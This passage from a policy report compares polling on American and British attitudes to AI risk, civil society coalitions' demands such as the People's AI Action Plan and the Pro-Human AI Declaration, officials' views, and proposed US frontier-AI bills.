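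The result also predates the events of the summer and autumn, so AI may rank higher now. None of the September pollsters seems to have asked voters to rank AI against the cost of living or health care.

Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears does compare AI with other subjects. The university questioned just over 1,200 people in spring 2026, and Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* and Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) report the results:

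| Fear | Rank |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 1 (61.1%) |
| Another world war | 2 |
| AI harming the political process | 3 (51.9%) |
| AI hurting the economy | 7 (49.7%) |
| High medical bills | 18 |
| AI hurting the environment | Just below medical bills |
| AI replacing people at work | In the top 25, just below climate change |
| AI harming personal relationships | In the top 25, just below climate change |

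AI ranked third, but the survey has a margin of error of 3.79 points, which Popular Science warns is too large to determine the order of the fears ranked third to tenth. People could also report many fears, so a high rank doesn't show that a fear is anyone's main one. AI's place in the top ten doesn't show that fear of it has grown either, because the researchers first asked about it in 2026.

None of the AI fears in either report is about extinction. The highest-ranking ones are about politics and the economy, and they concern the country rather than the respondent's own job. In March 2026, YouGov asked about extinction alongside other worries, but about technology in general rather than AI specifically. It found that 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, about half as many as were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation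 (84%), privacy (83%) or children's development (79%).

When pollsters ask who will do the harm, more people say humans than machines (52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's poll). CBS News asked about each danger separately and found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. AI researchers answered similarly in 2024, most often naming malicious use and misuse in response to the UCL team's open question. On this point, the public is closer to the typical researcher than to the signatories who warn mainly about losing control of AI.

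Control ranks much higher in AP-NORC's list of government priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but nearly as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, while about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Since people could call everything important, the poll doesn't show which goals they would put first if they had to choose. Some respondents may also have taken "under human control" to mean being able to reach a human at the bank, whereas the signatories of the superintelligence statement mean keeping control of machines cleverer than any person.

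Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, expressed both fears to the Associated Press. He said his number one concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and imagined driverless trucks running day and night along the motorway. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control how AI evolves. He might well have counted as concerned about human survival in Quinnipiac's survey, though an open question would have put him under jobs.

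### Slow down, but don't stop

The public supports some of the letters' proposals much more than others. The mildest are extremely popular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or didn't answer.

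Stopping is another matter. Support for it ranges from "very few" to nearly half, depending mostly on what else is on offer:

| Poll | Options or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development of more advanced AI, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | Stop AI completely, among other choices | Very few in favour |

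Politico's poll had no obvious option for people who wanted a slowdown, so many of them probably chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, and it was the most popular answer by a wide margin. Quinnipiac also found 30% support for stopping until someone can evaluate the systems, while CBS found almost no support for stopping completely. Stopping until the systems can be evaluated is a much smaller commitment, which helps to explain the difference.

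Between 30% and 48% of US adults, depending on the options offered, therefore supported something like the pause letter's demand in September 2026, three and a half years after its publication. Quinnipiac's 30% is the closest of these results to a measure of support for the superintelligence statement, which also makes going ahead conditional on safety. The match is rough because the statement would ban only superintelligence, not other powerful systems. *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for the means to slow down, is probably closest to what most people want.

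It is less clear what people would give up for a slowdown. When Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Yet CBS News reports that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. They also don't want AI stopped because they expect it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. A slowdown that China joined would satisfy both the wish for safety and the wish to stay ahead of China. If China refused, many people would have to choose between the two, and support for slowing down could fall considerably.

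People can want a slowdown without trusting those who call for one. Politico found that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. So a good part of the public must distrust these executives but share their stated fear, or something like it.

### Party and age

In 2023, there was almost no political divide over whether AI might cause human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. The issue has therefore become more polarized, a possibility raised in the title of the earlier online discussion.

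The partisan divide is still small by American standards. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each group, 17% thought it almost certain. Most of the difference was in the share who called the risk "significant", which was 26% among Harris voters and 17% among Trump voters.

Democrats and Republicans may be splitting faster over the pace of AI. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The pollsters used different methods, so the gap may not have grown from 5 points to 22 in four months.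 But by late September Trump had argued publicly against slowing down, and some of his supporters may have followed him. Others did not. In the Politico poll, more Trump voters wanted to pause (44%) than to continue (40%), while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

The evidence on age is mixed. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But in YouGov's poll a few months earlier, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right (28% versus 18%). AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that in an Axios Harris survey of 2,123 adults in May 2025, 91% of baby boomers but 74% of Generation Z wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Almost any cautious older person would agree with that phrase, whatever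 they thought about AI. Young people may have become the more worried group since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that their concern was still rising in June 2026, along with worry about jobs.

CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. At least in polls, then, people who worry about work seem more likely, not less, to worry about catastrophe.

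It is unclear whether using AI makes people more or less afraid of it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The surveys asked about different fears, and the typical user has also changed. Frequent users in early 2023 were enthusiasts who probably read about AI, whereas about half of US adults now use chatbots.

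### Americans are not the world

Every poll cited so far in this section is American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Of the 32 countries in the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, the United States had the largest share of people who thought AI would make their country's economy worse. Majorities of Americans also expected AI to worsen online disinformation and the job market, a more pessimistic view than in most of the other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI than the rest, and adds that not every country is pessimistic.

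Experience with AI may be part of the reason. In the US, 49% of workers said AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. Ipsos also blames a wider distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful. If that is right, some of the fear in US polls is about who controls AI, and might not appear in countries where people trust their government and employers more.

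Quinnipiac's 73% is not a reliable estimate for Brazil, India or even Canada. People in more optimistic countries are not necessarily less afraid of extinction, because general pessimism is a poor guide to particular fears. For example, Americans are more pessimistic than most about the job market, yet American workers are less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

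## What do civil society groups and the people most exposed to AI want addressed?

National polls give every adult's answer the same weight, but AI affects some people much more than others. A benefit claimant whose payments depend on an algorithm, or a family living beside a data centre, may have worries that barely show up in a national average. Unions, rights groups and churches often say they speak for such people. These groups' written demands since 2023 overlap only partly with the scientists' open letters, although a declaration in March 2026 brought together some from each side.

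### The 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first in a series of international AI summits, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The organisers were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression.

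The full text, which the TUC published, calls the summit a "closed door event" too focused on speculation about remote existential risks. The signatories wanted attention for problems already affecting people, such as employers firing workers by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and technology giants squeezing out small businesses and artists.

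The letter's signatories asked only that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to AI's harms have an equal say at the summit and in whatever followed it. They proposed no law, regulator or ban. They also didn't deny that future AI might be dangerous. They wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they disagreed mainly about what to address first and who should take part.

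Job losses are among the public's biggest worries about AI, but the letter's examples include only people fired by an algorithm, not people whose work is automated. That may reflect what unions were dealing with in 2023, when they could already challenge unfair dismissals but mass automation was still mostly a forecast.

### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, more than 90 US organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan, days before the Trump administration was due to publish its own AI action plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, was one of the conveners. In the launch announcement, it and its partners objected to companies pushing unsafe AI into schools, workplaces, hospitals and children's screens, and to its use in immigration and policing. They also said that the spread of AI was harming air and water, and that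 technology monopolies were harming ordinary people.

The members share the aims of public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. They also believe that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected should determine where AI is used, and should be able to decide that some AI is never used at all. They do not really have a joint plan, and the organisers wrote that the "concrete pathways" would come from each member's separate work.

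Civil society groups have very different grievances about AI. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, said nurses support AI that helps them care for patients but not AI that the industry uses to cut labour costs. KeShaun Pearson, who runs Memphis Community Against Pollution, was angry about environmental damage from data centres. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach would deepen inequality and threaten access to reliable news.

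About ten of the members are environmental groups, whereas the pause letter's signers rarely mentioned the environment in interviews. None of the members works mainly on extinction, and the launch announcement mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence.

### Paris and Delhi

Campaigners also made demands at the summits that followed Bletchley. Around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the digital rights group Access Now published a *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. Its signatories wanted companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This demand is much firmer than anything in the 2023 letter, and it overlaps with the fears of some scientists who signed the pause letter, such as Phillip Isola.

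Others were more interested in market power. *Reframing Impact* (2026), an AI Now Institute essay on the summits, reports that many groups wanted support for public-interest AI to come with strong competition policy, because they thought it would fail otherwise.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 moved away from catastrophic risk towards AI for the informal economy and wider access to computing power, which civil society had wanted for years. In *Trust in what we see*, WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed this change but thought the agenda was incomplete without human rights.

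Most other verdicts were harsher. Amnesty International, in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), called the involvement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports objections to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare, and the argument that voluntary pledges can't replace enforced rules. The Institute for Human Rights and Business warned in *India AI Summit* that algorithms might shut marginalised people out of welfare schemes, and wanted more attention to Indigenous communities' intellectual property. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* that few Indian groups were taking part, consistent with a wider closing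 of civic space in the country.

Campaigners made much the same complaint about the 2023 Bletchley summit, where the hosts wanted to discuss catastrophe, and the Delhi summit, where the hosts wanted to discuss development. This suggests that the focus on extinction was not the main reason civil society was kept out in 2023.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt to unite these groups with people worried about superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March 2026, contains 33 principles under five headings. According to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

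Nguyen (2026) describes that gathering in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in January, and none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, union officials, organisers from the left of the Democratic Party and Trump supporters. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said she had repeatedly seen corporate interests come to dominate meetings because of their size and funding. Participants agreed on far more than they expected, and even the least popular principle had 94% support.

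*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes something for every group that took part. For those who fear losing control of AI, it repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence from the institute's 2025 statement, though it does not use the word "extinction". For unions, it demands democratic support before AI transforms work. For religious groups, it includes a principle that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, and for parents, a prohibition on exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

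Coalitions often work this way, but it makes the signatures hard to interpret. In the version of Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dated to the New Orleans meeting, the preamble carries only the institute's name, and the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union could have pressed lawmakers on child safety alone, but that they would feel more pressure from several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents together. Her signature is good evidence that the union wants guardrails for AI in schools, but weak evidence that teachers are very worried about superintelligence.

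The organisations that signed include three from the labour movement: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Religious and family groups include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and the Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI, PauseAI and several local AI safety societies also signed, as did consumer and democracy groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause. *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report, put the total at more than 40 organisations on release. By May 2026 the list had more than 200 entries, but many are tiny firms, some appear twice, one is a network that researches extraterrestrial intelligence, and one is listed only as "Self". The total is therefore much less informative than the names near the top.

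### Who stayed out

Only about ten of the organisations behind the People's AI Action Plan are also on the Declaration's list. As of May 2026, the list did not include the AI Now Institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the racial justice group Color Of Change, the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East or the AFL-CIO. The Future of Life Institute at first told journalists that the AFL-CIO had signed, but according to a correction in Nguyen's article, the signatory is the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

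An organisation may not have signed the Declaration because it refused, because nobody asked it, or because its board had not yet decided. Some groups, such as racial justice organisations, might agree with the whole text but hesitate to sign because it omits their main concern. None of its 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing, immigration enforcement or the environment, which are central to the People's AI Action Plan and to much of the criticism of the Delhi summit.

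Support has also gone the other way. In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups led a letter to Congress about employers' use of AI, which they said could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent. Oxfam America, a member of the People's AI Action Plan, did the same. So the division between the two sides is not absolute, at least when it comes to signing a letter that another group wrote.

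| Document | Main harms | Remedies | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Rishi Sunak, October 2023 | Firing by algorithm, unfair profiling, surveillance, corporate power | An equal say for affected communities | Over 100, including union federations and rights groups |
| Statement on AI in warfare, Paris, 2025 | Faster and larger military attacks, less accountability | Stop supplying AI for the kill chain | Organisations and individuals |
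| People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI in policing, immigration, schools and hospitals; pollution; monopolies | Community control, including the right to refuse AI | Over 90 US groups, many of them environmental, labour or racial justice groups |
| Responses to the Delhi summit, February 2026 | Surveillance, exclusion from welfare, lack of participation | Enforceable rules based on human rights | Separate statements by rights groups |
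| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Replacement of people, loss of control, harm to children, concentrated power | Ban on superintelligence for now, safety tests, liability for companies and executives | Unions, religious and parents' groups, AI safety groups |

Corporate power is the most consistent theme. It appears in the 2023 letter, the People's AI Action Plan, the Declaration and the arguments about competition policy at the summits. Campaigners who rarely discuss extinction share this worry with AI risk specialists who often do, since power centralisation was the second most common choice in the Delphi study.

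### People whom algorithms judge

Organisations wrote these documents, so they cannot show what affected people themselves think. The best survey evidence comes from Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They asked about eight uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, rather than about AI in general.

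The two institutes included extra people from groups that ordinary surveys tend to miss. The final sample had 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian or Asian British people and 198 Black or Black British people. Interviewers telephoned 222 people who didn't use the internet or preferred not to answer online. The institutes then weighted the answers so that the overall results still described the whole population.

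These groups are hard to recruit, which helps explain why they are missing elsewhere. The team compared nine survey companies and chose the one best able to reach minorities. It wanted 380 respondents from each ethnic group, but the company had only 353 Black people on its panel. The team invited all of them, and just over half took part.

The survey needed these extra respondents because the national average can't show what small groups think. On police use of facial recognition, 39% of the public were concerned, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, so an 18-point difference in their answers moves the national figure by less than one point. With 198 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points before adjusting for weighting, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

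Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the study, told Communications of the ACM (*What Do You Think About AI?*) that these tools are known to affect minority ethnic communities disproportionately. More than 60% of both groups worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public.

Concern about AI that helps decide who gets welfare benefits follows a similar pattern, at 59% among the public and 71% among Black respondents. Two years earlier, 44% of the public were concerned, though the two samples weren't identical. The most common worries respondents chose from a list were that officials would rely too heavily on the technology and that it would fail to account for individual circumstances, at 60% each.

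Campaigners often describe algorithms as a threat to fair treatment, but 39% of the public thought AI would be less likely to discriminate than welfare officers, and 44% thought it would be less likely to do so than bank staff deciding on loans. Some of these people may be wrong about the technology, while others may have a low opinion of officials and bank staff, perhaps from experience.

People in disadvantaged groups were not uniformly more negative about AI. Among both Black and Asian respondents, 80% thought general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. People on low incomes were slightly less concerned than average about chatbots (42% against 47%), but they were also less likely to see benefits in most uses of AI. Their overall opinion of AI was still lower after the researchers allowed for age, education and other characteristics. The Responsible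 Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the UK government's tracking survey, offers a possible explanation. It reports that people with little digital experience recognise AI's benefits to society but are less likely to expect any for themselves.

The respondents wanted fairly ordinary protections. Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same about procedures for appealing against its decisions. Most (88%) thought it important for the government or regulators, not just companies, to have the power to stop a product that risks serious harm. These wishes are compatible with almost every document in the table. The survey had no questions about superintelligence or extinction, so we can't tell from it whether people with more immediate problems care less about those dangers than everyone else.

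### Exclusion in India

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a policy report on how AI affects people who have less protection than those in Britain, a rich country with courts and regulators that can hear complaints. According to its researchers, political actors in India, including the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, have used generative AI to demonise religious minorities. They also say the state has deployed opaque systems that allow mass surveillance, cut people off from essential services and delete voters from the electoral roll.

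Unlike the British survey, the Indian report documents harms and doesn't measure how many people worry about them. It can't show that Indians in general see AI this way, and the Ipsos polling suggests that people in many countries are more hopeful about AI than Americans or the British. But someone can be hopeful about AI and still lose a food ration because of it. The report also describes a government using AI against some of its own citizens. This danger is much less prominent in the British results, where people mostly feared mistakes and poor judgement, but authoritarian use of AI was among AI researchers' leading concerns in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

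### Workers, artists and neighbours

Workers' fears depend on what AI is likely to do to their jobs. The nurses whom Kennedy represents fear that hospitals will use AI to save on staff and that patients will suffer. In 2023, Kate Bell of the TUC was more concerned about software that decides whom to hire and fire. By May 2026, the threat of replacement had become more concrete for some workers. Democracy Now!'s *Data centers and AI* reports that Meta had sent layoff notices to about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, as it shifted towards AI.

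These worries call for different remedies. A right to appeal against an algorithm's decision would help a warehouse worker fired unfairly by software, but not a programmer whose whole team has been laid off. The programmer might want retraining, a share of the profits or a slower pace of development. Surveys that offer "job losses" as a single item don't capture most of these differences.

Performers were unusually visible among the Declaration's supporters. SAG-AFTRA signed it, as did voice actors, audiobook narrators and more than ten individuals who gave the union as their affiliation. The preamble lists "creators" first among the people AI might replace, but none of the principles covers copyright or payment for artists whose work companies use to train AI. AI researchers may be more sympathetic to artists on this subject than the British public, since they took a stricter view in the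 UCL survey.

These documents barely mention the people who do AI's least pleasant jobs. The 2023 letter, the announcement of the People's AI Action Plan and the Declaration all leave out content moderators and data labellers, who sort and describe the material AI systems learn from. So does the pause letter, although one signer, Alan Winfield, was angry about how moderators are treated. At the Delhi summit, IT for Change (2026), an Indian organisation, held a discussion of minimum political, economic and ecological conditions for every stage of producing AI, which would presumably include this work. A national survey in Britain or the United States is unlikely to reach many of these workers, because companies often hire them in poorer countries.

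Residents near data centres have voiced their concerns mainly through protest. In *The People vs AI*, Chow and Booth describe nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who gathered in Virginia to oppose the environmental and social effects of data centres. They blamed corporate greed, and were turning to protests, lawsuits and the coming midterm elections. These activists were committed opponents, not a representative sample of people who live near data centres, some of whom may welcome the tax revenue or construction jobs. But some harms from AI have little to do with what the software does. Neighbours would face the same noise and electricity bills even if the AI were perfectly fair, accurate and obedient.

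### Whom do the organisations represent?

Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the signatories of the 2023 letter "represent the interests of millions of people" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The claim is strongest for the unions, because the TUC's member unions have 5.5 million members, who can vote their leaders out or leave. In Pitkin's terms, union leaders have both authorization and accountability, unlike the scientists and most campaigners.

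Even so, members usually choose union leaders for their record on pay and conditions, and few will have considered the leaders' views on AI. Most British workers don't belong to a union. The totals also overlap, because the TUC belongs to some of the international confederations that signed alongside it. A signature from a body connected with a union also counts for less than one from the union itself. The correction about the AFL-CIO therefore mattered, because it showed that the signatory was an institute with a similar name rather than America's largest union federation.

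Most advocacy groups have no comparable members. Their staff answer to a board and, in practice, to their funders. Someone misidentified by facial recognition can't vote out the head of a privacy group that campaigns on the issue. The group may still be right and sincere, and Montanaro's argument that self-appointed representatives can sometimes be democratic applies here as much as it does to Oxfam. But outsiders need some other way to tell whether a group speaks for the people it mentions.

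Humans First, one of the Declaration's signatories, shows how quickly a group can change whom it claims to represent. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* described engineers there who worried about human creativity and neighbours who wondered whether data centres would raise their electricity bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, one of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an America First AI policy. Some people had come to the meeting because they liked the group's politics-free approach, and they presumably had no say in the change.

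The Future of Life Institute has a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Its announcement of the Declaration describes a growing movement of ordinary Americans, but also an advertising campaign of up to $8 million to reach them. Joe Allen, a fellow of Humans First who attended the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen that no amount of money or media could engineer such a movement. Javorsky acknowledged that a room full of civil society groups might believe it was representative, but said "you have to actually validate those with real people".

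Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026, that presented them with pairs of opposing statements. In the results displayed alongside the Declaration, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. This is useful evidence that the principles don't offend people, but support for one of two statements depends heavily on how attractive the other is. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% supported stopping, although its question covered all AI rather than just superintelligence. The institute's poll also doesn't show which of the 33 principles voters would put first.

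Civil society groups' demands can also be compared with what the people they mention tell pollsters. The British survey supports campaigners on the need for regulation and a right of appeal. It also supports the central complaint of the 2023 letter, because 50% of the public said their views and values were not represented in decisions about AI, while 27% said they were. However, this view was most common among older people, whom campaigners don't often mean when they speak of communities excluded from AI policy. It was held by 57% of those aged 65 to 74, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24.

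In Just Security's *Beyond AI safety narratives*, a group of advocates describe working towards full bans on some tools, including facial recognition. But in a survey of the British public, 91% thought police use of facial recognition was beneficial. Black respondents were much more worried than average, but fewer than six in ten were fairly or very concerned. The survey didn't ask about a ban, and people can see benefits in a technology that they would still like to restrict. Yet it seems likely that these advocates want tighter restrictions than most of the public does, and perhaps tighter than many of the people they are trying to protect want.

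Specialists can find a harm before those who suffer from it know what is causing it. Only 18% of the British public had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. A claimant whose payments stop may not know that software was involved, so she won't mention it when a pollster asks what worries her about AI. The advocates writing in Just Security describe their work as investigating and exposing such systems. If they had waited for public concern, some of these systems might have run for years without anyone objecting. Concern about automated welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59% in two years, which would fit the idea that people come to share specialists' concerns once they learn more, though awareness of the technology had hardly changed.

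Scientists who warn about superintelligence also say they have noticed a danger that most people haven't met yet, and a rights group that defends its own warnings this way can't consistently reject the same defense from them. But the two kinds of warning differ in how other people can check them. Once campaigners reveal that an algorithm has been cutting people's benefits, claimants can look at their own cases and confirm or dispute the account. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so those who warn about it have to persuade people by argument or by pointing to smaller failures along the way.

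## How do policymakers' priorities compare?

Policymakers decide which of these warnings lead to rules. Their priorities are hard to determine because politicians may say different things in confidential polls and on television, and may vote for a measure because it has enough support to pass.

### What officials have told pollsters

The most detailed survey covers local US officials, who write very little AI law. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials for researchers, surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 504 in May and June 2023. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford.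 About 57% of the officials were Republicans, 72% were men and most were over 60.

The officials said how they expected AI to affect their community or the country between 2025 and 2050. These are some of the results for both years combined:

| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Less data security | 64% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
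| Higher chance of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

Officials did not necessarily object to the surveillance they expected. Although 83% expected it to increase, more officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition, a measure some rights groups want. The survey asked about 17 effects, but not about extinction or loss of control, so it can't show how officials ranked the dangers that feature most in the scientists' letters.

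Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be good and 35% expected it to be bad, but a year later 22% expected it to be good and 55% bad. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT probably contributed a lot to the increased support for regulation, though they can't rule out other causes. The pause letter came out shortly before the second survey, and the extinction statement appeared during the two months it ran.

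The two policies the officials liked best would have pleased unions and privacy groups. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support and retraining for workers at risk of automation had 76%, just ahead of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms but disagreed more about what the government should do. Just over half of the officials felt they weren't informed enough to make decisions about AI.

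In May 2023, at about the same time, YouGov ran a smaller survey of 108 British members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. More were optimistic about AI than pessimistic (44% against 27%), according to Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* But 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 63% thought AI's impact would not be fairly distributed. Only 6% trusted regulators to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). With 108 respondents, the margin of error is about nine points, and Britain has since elected a new House of Commons.

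### What politicians say in public

Newer evidence comes mainly from speeches and bills. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his essay urging a slower pace, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But Trump also signed a voluntary AI accord with the heads of leading technology companies that month. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, said in a speech that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

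Other governments have sounded more like Sanders than Trump, though usually in milder words. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) notes that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In Britain, Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the House of Lords, leads a campaign on advanced AI through ControlAI, according to Fortune (2026). The British government is more guarded. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, junior minister Narayan (2026) says that many experts take a possible loss of control seriously, without stating the government's own view. Even this is a change from the Swedish opinion pieces published up to 2023, in which no politician wrote mainly about long-term risk.

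Politicians also choose their reasons with an audience in mind. Representative Don Beyer justified one bill by citing recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Representative Ted Lieu's office justified another by citing an incident and an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. Both men may have found the experts, the incidents and the polls persuasive, but we can't tell from their press releases which mattered most.

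### What Congress has proposed

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had four major proposals on the most capable AI models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

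The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require frontier companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than extinction, and an AI-assisted attack on one large hospital might meet it. But a million people losing their jobs over five years would not count as a single incident, and neither would a hiring system that rejects older applicants.

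Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

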